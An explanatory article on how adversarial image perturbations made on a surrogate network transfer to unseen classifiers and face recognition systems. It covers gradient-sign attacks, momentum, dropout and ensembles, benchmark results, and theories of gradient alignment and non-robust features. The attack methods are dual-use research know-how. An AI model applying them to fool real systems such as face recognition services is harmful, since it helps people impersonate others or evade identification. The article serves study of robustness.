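# Transfer of adversarial examples between neural feature extractors, and the use of dropout in surrogate attacks

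## Basic concepts: surrogate attacks, feature extractors and dropout

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a neural network gives a wrong output. Many adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another that the attacker has never seen, even when the two networks differ in design and training data. Transfer lets someone attack a closed system, such as a commercial face recognition service, by experimenting only on a network of their own. The success rate varies enormously with the method, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to raise it. One method that needs relatively little computation is dropout, which randomly switches off units in the attacker's own network while the attack runs.

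### Budgets, surrogates and access

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for a network that assigns labels. The attacker looks for an altered image $x^{adv}$ with $f(x^{adv}) \neq y$, subject to

$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The left-hand side is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and budgets usually refer to that scale, so a budget of 8 allows a shift of about 3% of the full range. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Targeted attacks transfer less readily.

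The surrogate is the network on which the attacker computes the perturbation. The target is the unseen network that the perturbed image should fool (an untargeted attack still has a target in this sense). Attacks differ in how much the attacker can learn about the target beforehand. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients without a separate surrogate. With query-based access, the attacker submits images and receives outputs, which may be full scores or only a final label. With transfer-only access, the attacker receives no outputs from the target and relies on the surrogate. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, adopted the transfer-only setting and allowed the attacker one attempt per pair of faces. They objected to query-based attacks on the practical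 grounds that these need a large number of queries, which the target's operator can detect fairly easily.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and also reported that such examples transfer between networks. They split the training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves, trained small networks on each half, and perturbed test images until one network misclassified all of them. A network of the same design, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9% of those images, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same strength. When they increased the average distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1 (on pixel values between 0 and 1), the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the larger size.

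Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that different networks fooled by the same image often agree on the wrong label. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that adversarial examples also transfer between models other than neural networks, even ones as different as decision trees and logistic regression. When they trained neural networks on separate portions of MNIST, at least 49% of the adversarial examples made on one network fooled another. They also trained surrogates on labels they got by querying the target, so part of their work falls between query-based and transfer-only access.

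### Classifiers and feature extractors

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. It computes one score, or logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss

$$J(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. An untargeted attack on a classifier typically changes the image so as to raise this loss again.

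Face recognition does not fit that scheme, because the people whom a deployed system has to recognise are usually absent from its training data. Developers often train the network as a classifier over the identities they do have, and then set the final classification layer aside. The remaining network is a feature extractor. It turns an image into a vector $F(x)$, the embedding, which face systems scale to length one. To compare two photographs, the system computes the distance

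$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|F(x_1) - F(x_2)\|_2$$

and declares a match if $d$ lies below a threshold $t$. For vectors of length one, $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A threshold on distance is therefore also a threshold on angle, and $d$ runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 2 for opposite ones.

A stricter threshold lets in fewer strangers but rejects more genuine users. The false acceptance rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches. Zhong and Deng used 6,000 pairs of photographs from LFW, a public face recognition benchmark, to set each network's threshold so that its false acceptance rate was one in a thousand.

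An attack on such a system can aim for impersonation or dodging. In impersonation, the attacker perturbs a photograph of one person until its embedding is close enough to somebody else's. In dodging, the attacker pushes apart the embeddings of two photographs of the same person. Although neither goal involves a class label, the attacker can still work through the surrogate's class scores (a label-level attack). The attacker can also move the embedding directly (a feature-level attack).

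### Gradient-sign attacks

Most of the attacks that matter here build on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased. FGSM keeps only the signs of these rates and moves every pixel value up or down by the whole budget, $\epsilon$. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixel values, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more, because each value contributes its gradient times its shift, and that product is largest when the shift uses the whole budget and matches the gradient's sign. The loss would then rise by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so tiny contributions can add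 up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by shifting its pixel values by no more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

Real networks are only roughly linear, and the gradient at the original image can be a bad guide some distance away. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

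$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x .$$

The clipping operation pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. Clipping is redundant if the attack takes $T$ steps of $\epsilon/T$ each, as in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), because the image cannot leave the budget. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) instead took ten steps of size 1 under a budget of 8, so a pixel that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit at the eighth step and clipping holds it there. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a closely related attack, is clipped I-FGSM from a random starting point inside the budget.

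I-FGSM is much stronger than FGSM on the surrogate and, on image classifiers, usually weaker on other networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, described the dilemma as underfitting against overfitting: one big step fits even the surrogate poorly, while many greedy steps lead into a poor local maximum of the surrogate's loss that means little to any other network. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, accumulates the gradients of successive steps in a running total $g$ and follows the sign of that total:

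$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}, \qquad g_0 = 0 .$$

Raw gradients vary in size from step to step, so dividing each by the sum of its absolute values puts all steps on one scale. The decay factor $\mu$ controls how long old gradients count. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM. At $\mu = 1$, which Li and colleagues and Zhong and Deng both used, every step carries equal weight. In the 2017 experiments, with the classifier Inception-v3 as surrogate and its successor Inception-v4 as target, FGSM fooled the target on 28.2% of images, I-FGSM on 22.8% and MI-FGSM on 48.8%.

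Researchers routinely add two more techniques to these attacks. One is input diversity, which applies a random transformation to the image before each gradient computation, such as resizing it and padding it back to a fixed size. The perturbation then has to work on many slightly different versions of the image, so it depends less on how the surrogate responds to one exact arrangement of pixels.

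An attack on a model ensemble uses several surrogate networks instead of one and combines their logits, probabilities or losses. Dong and colleagues found that combining the logits worked best. An example that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another, but the attacker has to obtain all of the surrogates and compute gradients through each one.

### Ordinary dropout

Dropout was originally a remedy for overfitting during training. Let $h$ be the vector of activations in some layer, that is, the numbers that the layer passes on. At each training step the procedure draws a random mask $r$ of zeros and ones and multiplies it into the activations, element by element:

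$$\tilde{h} = r \odot h, \qquad r_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-q).$$

Each entry of the mask is 0 with probability $q$, the drop rate, and 1 otherwise. Training uses a new mask at every step, so the network cannot come to depend on any single unit. Dropout also approximates training many thinned-out networks that share one set of weights.

Masking lowers the average activation, so activations have to be rescaled to compensate. The original scheme uses no mask at test time and multiplies activations by $1-q$, where $q$ is the drop rate, to match the average that later layers received in training. The alternative divides activations by $1-q$ whenever the mask is on and leaves the unmasked network unchanged. For example, at a drop rate of 0.1, a unit with activation 2 passes on 2 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1.8, and dividing by 0.9 brings the average back to 2.

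An ordinary trained network with dropout has no randomness at test time, so the same image always produces the same output and the same gradient. Li and colleagues, for image classifiers, and Zhong and Deng, for face feature extractors, restored the randomness by applying dropout masks to already trained networks while computing the adversarial example, leaving the weights unchanged. Successive steps of the attack then use gradients from slightly different networks, which gives the attacker something like an ensemble without having to train several networks.

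### How researchers measure transfer

For classifiers the standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The choice of images affects the result. Li and colleagues kept only images that all nine of their networks classified correctly before the attack. Without such a filter, the ordinary mistakes of the target count as successes for the attacker. This probably matters in the benchmark that Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built to compare more than a hundred attacks. One of its targets, a network hardened by training on adversarial examples, is wrong on 40.0% of FGSM examples, 39.7% of I-FGSM examples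 and 40.6% of MI-FGSM examples. Figures that hardly move from one attack to the next look more like a background error rate than like transfer.

For impersonation the measure is the hit rate, the share of pairs whose embedding distance falls below the target's threshold once the attacker has perturbed the source photograph $x^{(s)}$ towards a photograph $x^{(t)}$ of someone else:

$$\text{Hit rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\big\|F(x_i^{(s),adv}) - F(x_i^{(t)})\big\|_2 < t_m\Big],$$

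where $t_m$ is the threshold of the target network $m$. Zhong and Deng computed it over 10,000 pairs, made by combining 100 source photographs with 100 photographs of other people. A hit requires the embedding to land near one chosen person, whereas an untargeted attack on a classifier only has to leave the correct class, so a hit rate of 40% and an attack success rate of 40% do not describe equally strong attacks. The hit rate also depends on the threshold: a looser one yields at least as many hits from the very same images.

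Perturbation budgets also differ. Li and colleagues used 8 out of 255, Zhong and Deng used 10, and Wang and colleagues used 16. The budget can matter a lot: in the 2013 MNIST experiment, a larger perturbation raised the error rate from 5.9% to 43%. A higher success rate at 16 than at 8 is therefore not evidence of a better method, and only comparisons within one experimental set-up provide much evidence.

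### The gap between surrogate and target

For the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues resized 1,000 images compatible with ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, to 224 by 224 pixels. Their surrogate was ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and the iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6 under the budget of 16. VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks of other designs. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another using a mechanism called attention. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

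| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 98.7 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 57.1 | 27.5 |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, almost every time, but it fools the vision transformer (ViT) only about one time in thirteen. FGSM fails on half the images even against the surrogate, yet it transfers better than I-FGSM to all four other networks. Success on the surrogate is therefore a poor predictor of success on other networks. Wang and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to overfitting, as Dong's group had nine years earlier. Adding momentum raises the success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16, from 17.7% to 37.4% on Inception-v3 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on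 ViT. The rate on ResNet-50 was already near its ceiling, so these gains must come from the direction of the perturbation rather than a stronger attack on the surrogate. With an ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates, the rate on ViT reaches 32.2%.

Higher success rates are possible with the same single surrogate and budget. The most successful attack in the benchmark, which combines many image transformations with random perturbations, fools ViT on 90.6% of images. However, Wang and colleagues found that several newer gradient-based attacks do no better than an older refinement of MI-FGSM. They attribute the gains reported in the original papers to unfair comparisons.

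## Why a perturbation made on one network fools another

The attacker uses only the surrogate to choose a direction in the space of images, and moving an image in that direction harms the target only if it also raises the target's loss. Over short distances, the gradients of the two networks determine how much the loss rises. It is harder to explain why separately trained networks would have similar gradients.

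### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the rise from a linear approximation. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image, and $g_t$ the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the target's loss by about $\delta \cdot g_t$. Suppose that the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$, instead of the change to each pixel. On the surrogate, the attacker then does best by moving the full distance along the gradient, so $\delta = \epsilon\, g_s / \|g_s\|_2$. The target's loss rises by

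$$\Delta J_t \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g_t\|_2 \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients.

The cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients is the gradient alignment. At 1, the transferred perturbation works as well as one computed on the target. At 0, it has no first-order effect, and below 0 it lowers the target's loss, which makes the correct label more likely. The length of the target's gradient, $\|g_t\|_2$, measures the target's sensitivity and does not depend on the surrogate. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out.

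If an image has two pixel values and the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4), a Euclidean step of length 1 along that gradient is (0.6, 0.8), because the gradient has length 5. On a target with gradient (4, 3), this step raises the loss by 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. An FGSM step with a per-pixel budget of 1 is (1, 1), because both entries of the surrogate's gradient are positive, and it raises the target's loss by 7. The table adds two more targets and lists each rise followed by the largest rise a white-box attacker could achieve.

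| Target | Gradient | Alignment with (3, 4) | Rise, Euclidean step | Rise, sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 4.8 of 5 | 7 of 7 |
| B | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 7 |
| C | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.48 of 0.5 | 0.7 of 0.7 |

The gradients of targets A and C align equally well with the surrogate's, but C's gradient is a tenth as long, so C's loss rises a tenth as much. Whether that rise of 0.48 is enough to change C's label depends on C's initial confidence, which is not part of the derivation.

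The cosine does not exactly measure how well a gradient-sign attack transfers. Target B's gradient is perpendicular to the surrogate's, yet the sign step still raises B's loss a little, because the signs agree on the pixel where B's gradient is larger in magnitude. In general, if a share $p$ of the target's total absolute gradient lies on pixels where the two signs agree, the sign step raises the loss by $2p-1$ times the white-box maximum. For B, $p$ is 4/7, so the increase is 1/7 of that maximum.

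A transferred attack can do damage even when agreement is weak, if the budget is large. With $p = 0.54$, barely better than chance, the transferred rise is 8% of the white-box rise. As long as the linear approximation holds, a transferred attack with a budget of 16 has the same effect as a white-box attack with a budget of 1.28, which is slightly more than Goodfellow and colleagues needed in their GoogLeNet example.

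Demontis and colleagues tested the derivation on models much smaller than GoogLeNet. One task was to tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones. The models included several kinds of linear and kernel classifiers, and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. When the gradients of a surrogate and target were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar, and the target's error under the transferred attack was closer to its error under a white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant, and an experiment on Android malware confirmed the main findings. Attacks made on surrogates trained with a fifth of the data transferred about as well as attacks made on those trained with all of it. These results don't establish how well alignment predicts transfer between large image classifiers.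 An attacker with transfer-only access also can't compute alignment, because that requires the target's gradient.

The random forests do not fit the gradient-alignment account. A random forest is a collection of decision trees and has no input gradient to align with, but digits perturbed on most other models fooled the forests at small perturbation budgets. One tree, for instance, split on whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A Euclidean attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold on every path through a tree. The malware attack altered only a few features per program, and the forests were much more robust to it.

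Some transfer therefore reflects a target's fragility to almost any widespread change. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, raise a similar objection to the usual tests on image classifiers. An untargeted attack with a budget of 16 may lower every network's accuracy just by damaging the image, even if the networks share no adversarial direction. They recommend a budget of 4 or targeted attacks, and they count only images that every system classifies correctly before the attack. The objection applies to the 2026 benchmark figures at a budget of 16, although distortion alone can hardly explain why MI-FGSM does so much better than I-FGSM at the same budget.

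### Shared directions and neighbouring boundaries

The input gradient of a logistic regression, a linear model, is a multiple of its weight vector, so models with similar weights have aligned gradients. Goodfellow's overview *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of threes and sevens, which end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that neural networks behave in much the same way. A 2017 study by Liu and colleagues found that this explanation did not hold for networks trained on ImageNet, according to Klause and Bunzel's *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

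Perfect alignment is unnecessary if a network is vulnerable in many directions at once. Suppose that changing a network's label takes a rise in loss of $\gamma$. A step of length $\epsilon$ straight along the gradient $g$ yields a rise of $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, so any direction will do if its cosine with the gradient is at least

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}.$$

At most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can satisfy this condition. The squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so $k$ such directions require $k\alpha^2 \le 1$. If a fifth of the maximum rise is enough, up to 25 directions qualify. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that one can always reach this bound, rounded down to a whole number, if the image has at least that many pixels. They used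 the construction to measure the space that the successful directions span, which they call the adversarial subspace.

For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper target. Random perturbations drawn from the space these directions spanned fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, only 15.18 directions fooled the surrogate and 2.24 fooled the target, but random perturbations from the space still fooled the target 63% of the time.

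These dimensions depend on the budget as well as the network. Doubling $\epsilon$ halves $\alpha$ and so quadruples the bound. The experiments used a Euclidean budget of 5 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about 46 levels out of 255 per pixel if spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit. A shared space of 25 dimensions under so large a budget does not imply one of similar size for photographs at a budget of 8. Evidence from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is mixed. *PubDef* (2023) took 264 adversarial examples of the same image, made on many different source networks, and looked for a few directions that accounted for most of the variation. It reports some evidence of a low-dimensional subspace for the perturbations from robust source networks. This only partly supports Tramèr's account, because most surrogates are ordinary networks.

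Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 away from a digit, and the gap between the two boundaries averaged 0.32. A perturbation with a length of about 2 would therefore usually cross both. Even when the target had been trained on adversarial examples, its boundary was only 0.63 away from the surrogate's. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions that led towards a digit of another class. These measurements make transfer less surprising, but they do not explain why the boundaries are so close, which is almost the same question as why perturbations transfer.

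A perturbation computed without any network is more informative about the cause. Tramèr's group averaged the images of threes and of sevens, then shifted every digit a distance of 4 towards the average of the opposite class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Directions that depend only on the data can thus fool several unrelated models, although the convolutional network lost the least accuracy.

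The same group constructed a case in which transfer fails. Linear and quadratic classifiers both separated threes from sevens with more than 98% accuracy, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The group then altered two central pixels in every image. In threes, one of these pixels was positive and the other negative, while in sevens both had the same sign. A linear model cannot use this pattern because neither pixel is informative alone, whereas a quadratic model can multiply the two values and identify the class from the sign of the product. After training on the altered images, both models remained easy to fool, but the linear model's adversarial examples no longer fooled the quadratic one, and flipping a central pixel's sign fooled only the quadratic one. Transfer therefore requires the models to rely on some of the same patterns, not just to be accurate and vulnerable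 on the same task.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that ordinary data sets are full of such shared patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

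$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label by perturbing the input. Ordinary training selects features only for how well they predict the label, so a network learns both robust and non-robust ones. Networks trained on samples from the same source probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that flips those features in one network also flips them in another. Both networks' losses are therefore steep in the directions that change these features.

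To test whether such features exist, the group trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 and used it to perturb each training image until the network assigned it to some other class $t$. They then relabelled the image as $t$, so an image that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on unperturbed photographs with correct labels.

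With $t$ chosen at random, the fresh network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The perturbations had carried enough information about class $t$ to teach a network to recognise real members of it. They may also have carried a little visible, robust information, and Gabriel Goh found that this could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment largely answers this objection. It determined $t$ from the true class, so that every dog was labelled, say, a cat. Visible dog features then predicted "cat" during training, and relying on them would give wrong answers on the test photographs, yet the network still reached 43.7%.

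The evidence for the link to transfer is weaker because it comes from only five architectures. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images using a ResNet-50, relabelled them, and trained each architecture on the resulting set. They then compared each one's test accuracy with how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. As the theory predicts, architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool.

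Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and networks trained on them learned nothing that generalised. This result supports the connection between transfer and useful features. It also shows that some adversarial examples involve no such features, a point Ilyas's group accepts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and treats them as weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

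Other work disputes what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless regularities in the data set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, they should support good representations by themselves, and finds that they are of little use outside the training paradigm they came from. This weakens the claim that non-robust features belong to the data alone, but it matters less for transfer between classifiers trained in the same way.

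*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) concludes that the features of ordinary networks need not overlap much, even when the networks have similar convolutional designs. If so, the theory's assumption that any two networks learn similar non-robust features is too strong. Partial overlap would also better fit the modest transfer rates of simple attacks.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

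If a perturbation adds features of a particular wrong class, two networks fooled by it should tend to predict that class. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, using three data sets of ten classes each. They considered only images that both networks had classified correctly and whose perturbed versions fooled the surrogate. The target could then classify the perturbed image correctly, make the same mistake as the surrogate or make a different one.

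Most fooled targets made the same mistake as the surrogate. Across pairs of networks, the share of examples that caused the same mistake had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the share that fooled the target at all, and both shares were highest within one family of architectures. But even when surrogate and target shared an architecture and started training from the same initial weights, about 20% of the examples from a targeted one-step attack led to different mistakes on one data set. A larger perturbation budget caused more of the same mistakes but did not reduce the different ones.

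Waseda's group explains both outcomes in terms of non-robust features. A perturbation of a cat photograph may add some features of dogs and some of frogs. A network then classifies the image as a dog or a frog depending on which features it relies on more. The group reports evidence that examples causing different mistakes can carry features of both wrong classes.

Two networks could also make at least some of the same mistakes simply because the perturbation weakens the evidence for the correct class and both networks rank the same similar class second. On ImageNet, many adversarial examples are classified as something close in meaning to the original, such as one brown dog breed mistaken for another (*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, 2021). Targeted attacks separate the two explanations better, since the attacker can choose a distant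 class. Their transfer rates on ImageNet are far below those of untargeted attacks (*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, 2021). The features that an attack on a standard surrogate adds for a chosen class are therefore often not the ones that another network uses to recognise it.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

A rough model helps to explain why more optimisation can make transfer worse. Split the surrogate's gradient into a part $c$ that it shares with other networks and a part $u_s$ of its own, and write the target's gradient as $c + u_t$. If the private parts are perpendicular to $c$ and to each other, the alignment is

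$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|c\|^2}{\sqrt{\|c\|^2+\|u_s\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c\|^2+\|u_t\|^2}} .$$

With $\|c\| = 1$ and private parts of length 3, the alignment is 0.1. Averaging the gradients of four surrogates with unrelated private parts leaves $c$ unchanged and halves the length of the private part to 1.5, which raises the alignment to about 0.18. This is one reason perturbations made on ensembles transfer better.

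I-FGSM overfits because it follows $u_s$ repeatedly, whereas FGSM uses it only once. The process resembles ordinary training, with the pixels in place of the weights and the surrogate in place of the training data. Success on the surrogate is like training accuracy, and it keeps improving after performance on unseen networks has stopped improving.

An attack that fools its surrogate more often can transfer less often, even between networks with the same architecture. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared attacks between two Inception-v3 networks that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the training examples. The iterative attack fooled the surrogate on more than 99% of images and FGSM fooled it least often, but the order appeared to reverse when the attacks were transferred to the other network.

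Demontis and colleagues measured a surrogate's irregularity by retraining it on ten different samples of the data and computing the variance of its loss at the attack point. Attacks computed on surrogates with high variance transferred worse. Perturbations computed on the more complex models also tended to be smaller, because a local peak in the loss lay close to the original image. On simpler, more strongly regularised models, the attack had to change the digits more visibly, and those changes transferred better.

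Part of I-FGSM's weakness may come from steps that cancel each other. Suppose it takes ten steps of 1.6, and the gradient's sign at some pixel is positive six times and negative four times. The pixel ends up only 3.2 from its original value, whereas FGSM would have moved it by the full 16. Momentum suppresses many of these reversals, so MI-FGSM's advantage may come from larger net movement as well as better directions.

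Demontis's group notes that examples the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence generally transfer better than examples that barely cross its boundary, so a weaker attack on the surrogate is not better in itself. This fits Tramèr's measurements, in which the attacker had to go slightly past the surrogate's boundary to reach the target's. Transfer suffers when the confidence comes from irregularities specific to the surrogate. Variance tuning, one remedy in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, cancels some of these irregularities by correcting each gradient towards the average gradient over a neighbourhood of the current image. Added to MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as surrogate, it leaves the success rate on the surrogate almost unchanged but more than doubles the rate on ViT, to 31.9%.

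### Why transfer is asymmetric

An attack may transfer well from one network to another but poorly in the other direction. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet classifiers. Adversarial examples made on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, while those made on Inception-v2 had much less effect on VGG-16. VGG-16 and its deeper relative VGG-19 were the best surrogates for every attack method in the study.

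Swapping the surrogate and the target leaves their gradient alignment unchanged but can change the size of the target's gradient. In the two-pixel example, a Euclidean step computed on the original surrogate, whose gradient is (3, 4), raises target C's loss by 0.48, while a step computed on C raises the surrogate's loss by 4.8. Sign steps can transfer unequally even when the two gradients have the same length. The surrogate's step (1, 1) raises target B's loss by 1, but B's step (1, −1) lowers the surrogate's loss by 1.

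Differences in gradient size probably do not explain VGG's record by themselves. They would make VGG-16 a hard target, but in the 2026 benchmark it was the easiest of the unseen networks to fool from ResNet-50. A likelier reason is that the path of an iterative attack depends on the surrogate. An attack on VGG may stay longer in directions that other networks share, while an attack on Inception-v2 may soon follow directions peculiar to that network. The 2018 study suggests that more recent networks have unusual features that limit transfer to their own family.

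### Convolutional networks, transformers and measures of similarity

The 2026 benchmark included three transformers besides ViT, all of which use elements of convolutional design. Wang and colleagues recorded the following attack success rates with MI-FGSM on ResNet-50.

| Target | Type | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | convolutional | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | convolutional | 37.4 |
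| Swin | transformer, attention within local windows | 28.1 |
| Visformer | transformer with convolutional layers | 26.2 |
| PiT | transformer with pooling between stages | 22.5 |
| ViT | plain transformer | 14.5 |

The rates decline gradually, with a larger drop from VGG-16 to Inception-v3 than from Inception-v3 to Swin. Plausibly, convolutional networks share a reliance on fine local patterns, and a plain transformer, which can relate distant patches from its first layer, relies on them less. These figures are not a test of that explanation, because the networks also differ in size and training.

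Architecture only partly predicts whether a perturbation will transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found weak transfer between two networks of the same architecture when only one had been trained for robustness, and stronger transfer between robust networks of different architectures. The features a network learns seem to matter more than its architecture, as the theory of non-robust features would predict.

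Recent work has therefore tried to predict transfer from the similarity of two networks' internal representations. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Feed the same $n$ images to both networks, record the activations of one layer in each as matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per image, and subtract the mean of every column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

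where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same relation to one another, up to rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common. The layers need not have the same number of units.

Klause and Bunzel computed CKA for many pairs of convolutional networks and tried to predict attack success from it. The similarity averaged 0.45 and ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. Early layers, which detect edges and textures, were the most alike. A decision-tree model predicted the success of transferred attacks with a reported accuracy of over 90%, but only for some types of attack, and the results varied across subsets of the data. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) also uses CKA to compare convolutional networks when estimating a system's exposure.

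CKA similarity and transfer are probably only loosely connected, because CKA compares how two networks respond to a set of natural images, whereas transfer depends on how their outputs change when an image moves in a direction that natural images rarely take. Two networks could arrange photographs almost identically in feature space and still have nearly perpendicular input gradients.

Experiments that deliberately alter similarity could provide stronger evidence than correlations. *AnchorRep* (2026) does this for language models by training a small add-on to a model so that, on harmful prompts, an intermediate layer's activations have a low CKA with those of a fixed reference model. The method is based on the hypothesis that attacks transfer between models because the models share representations.

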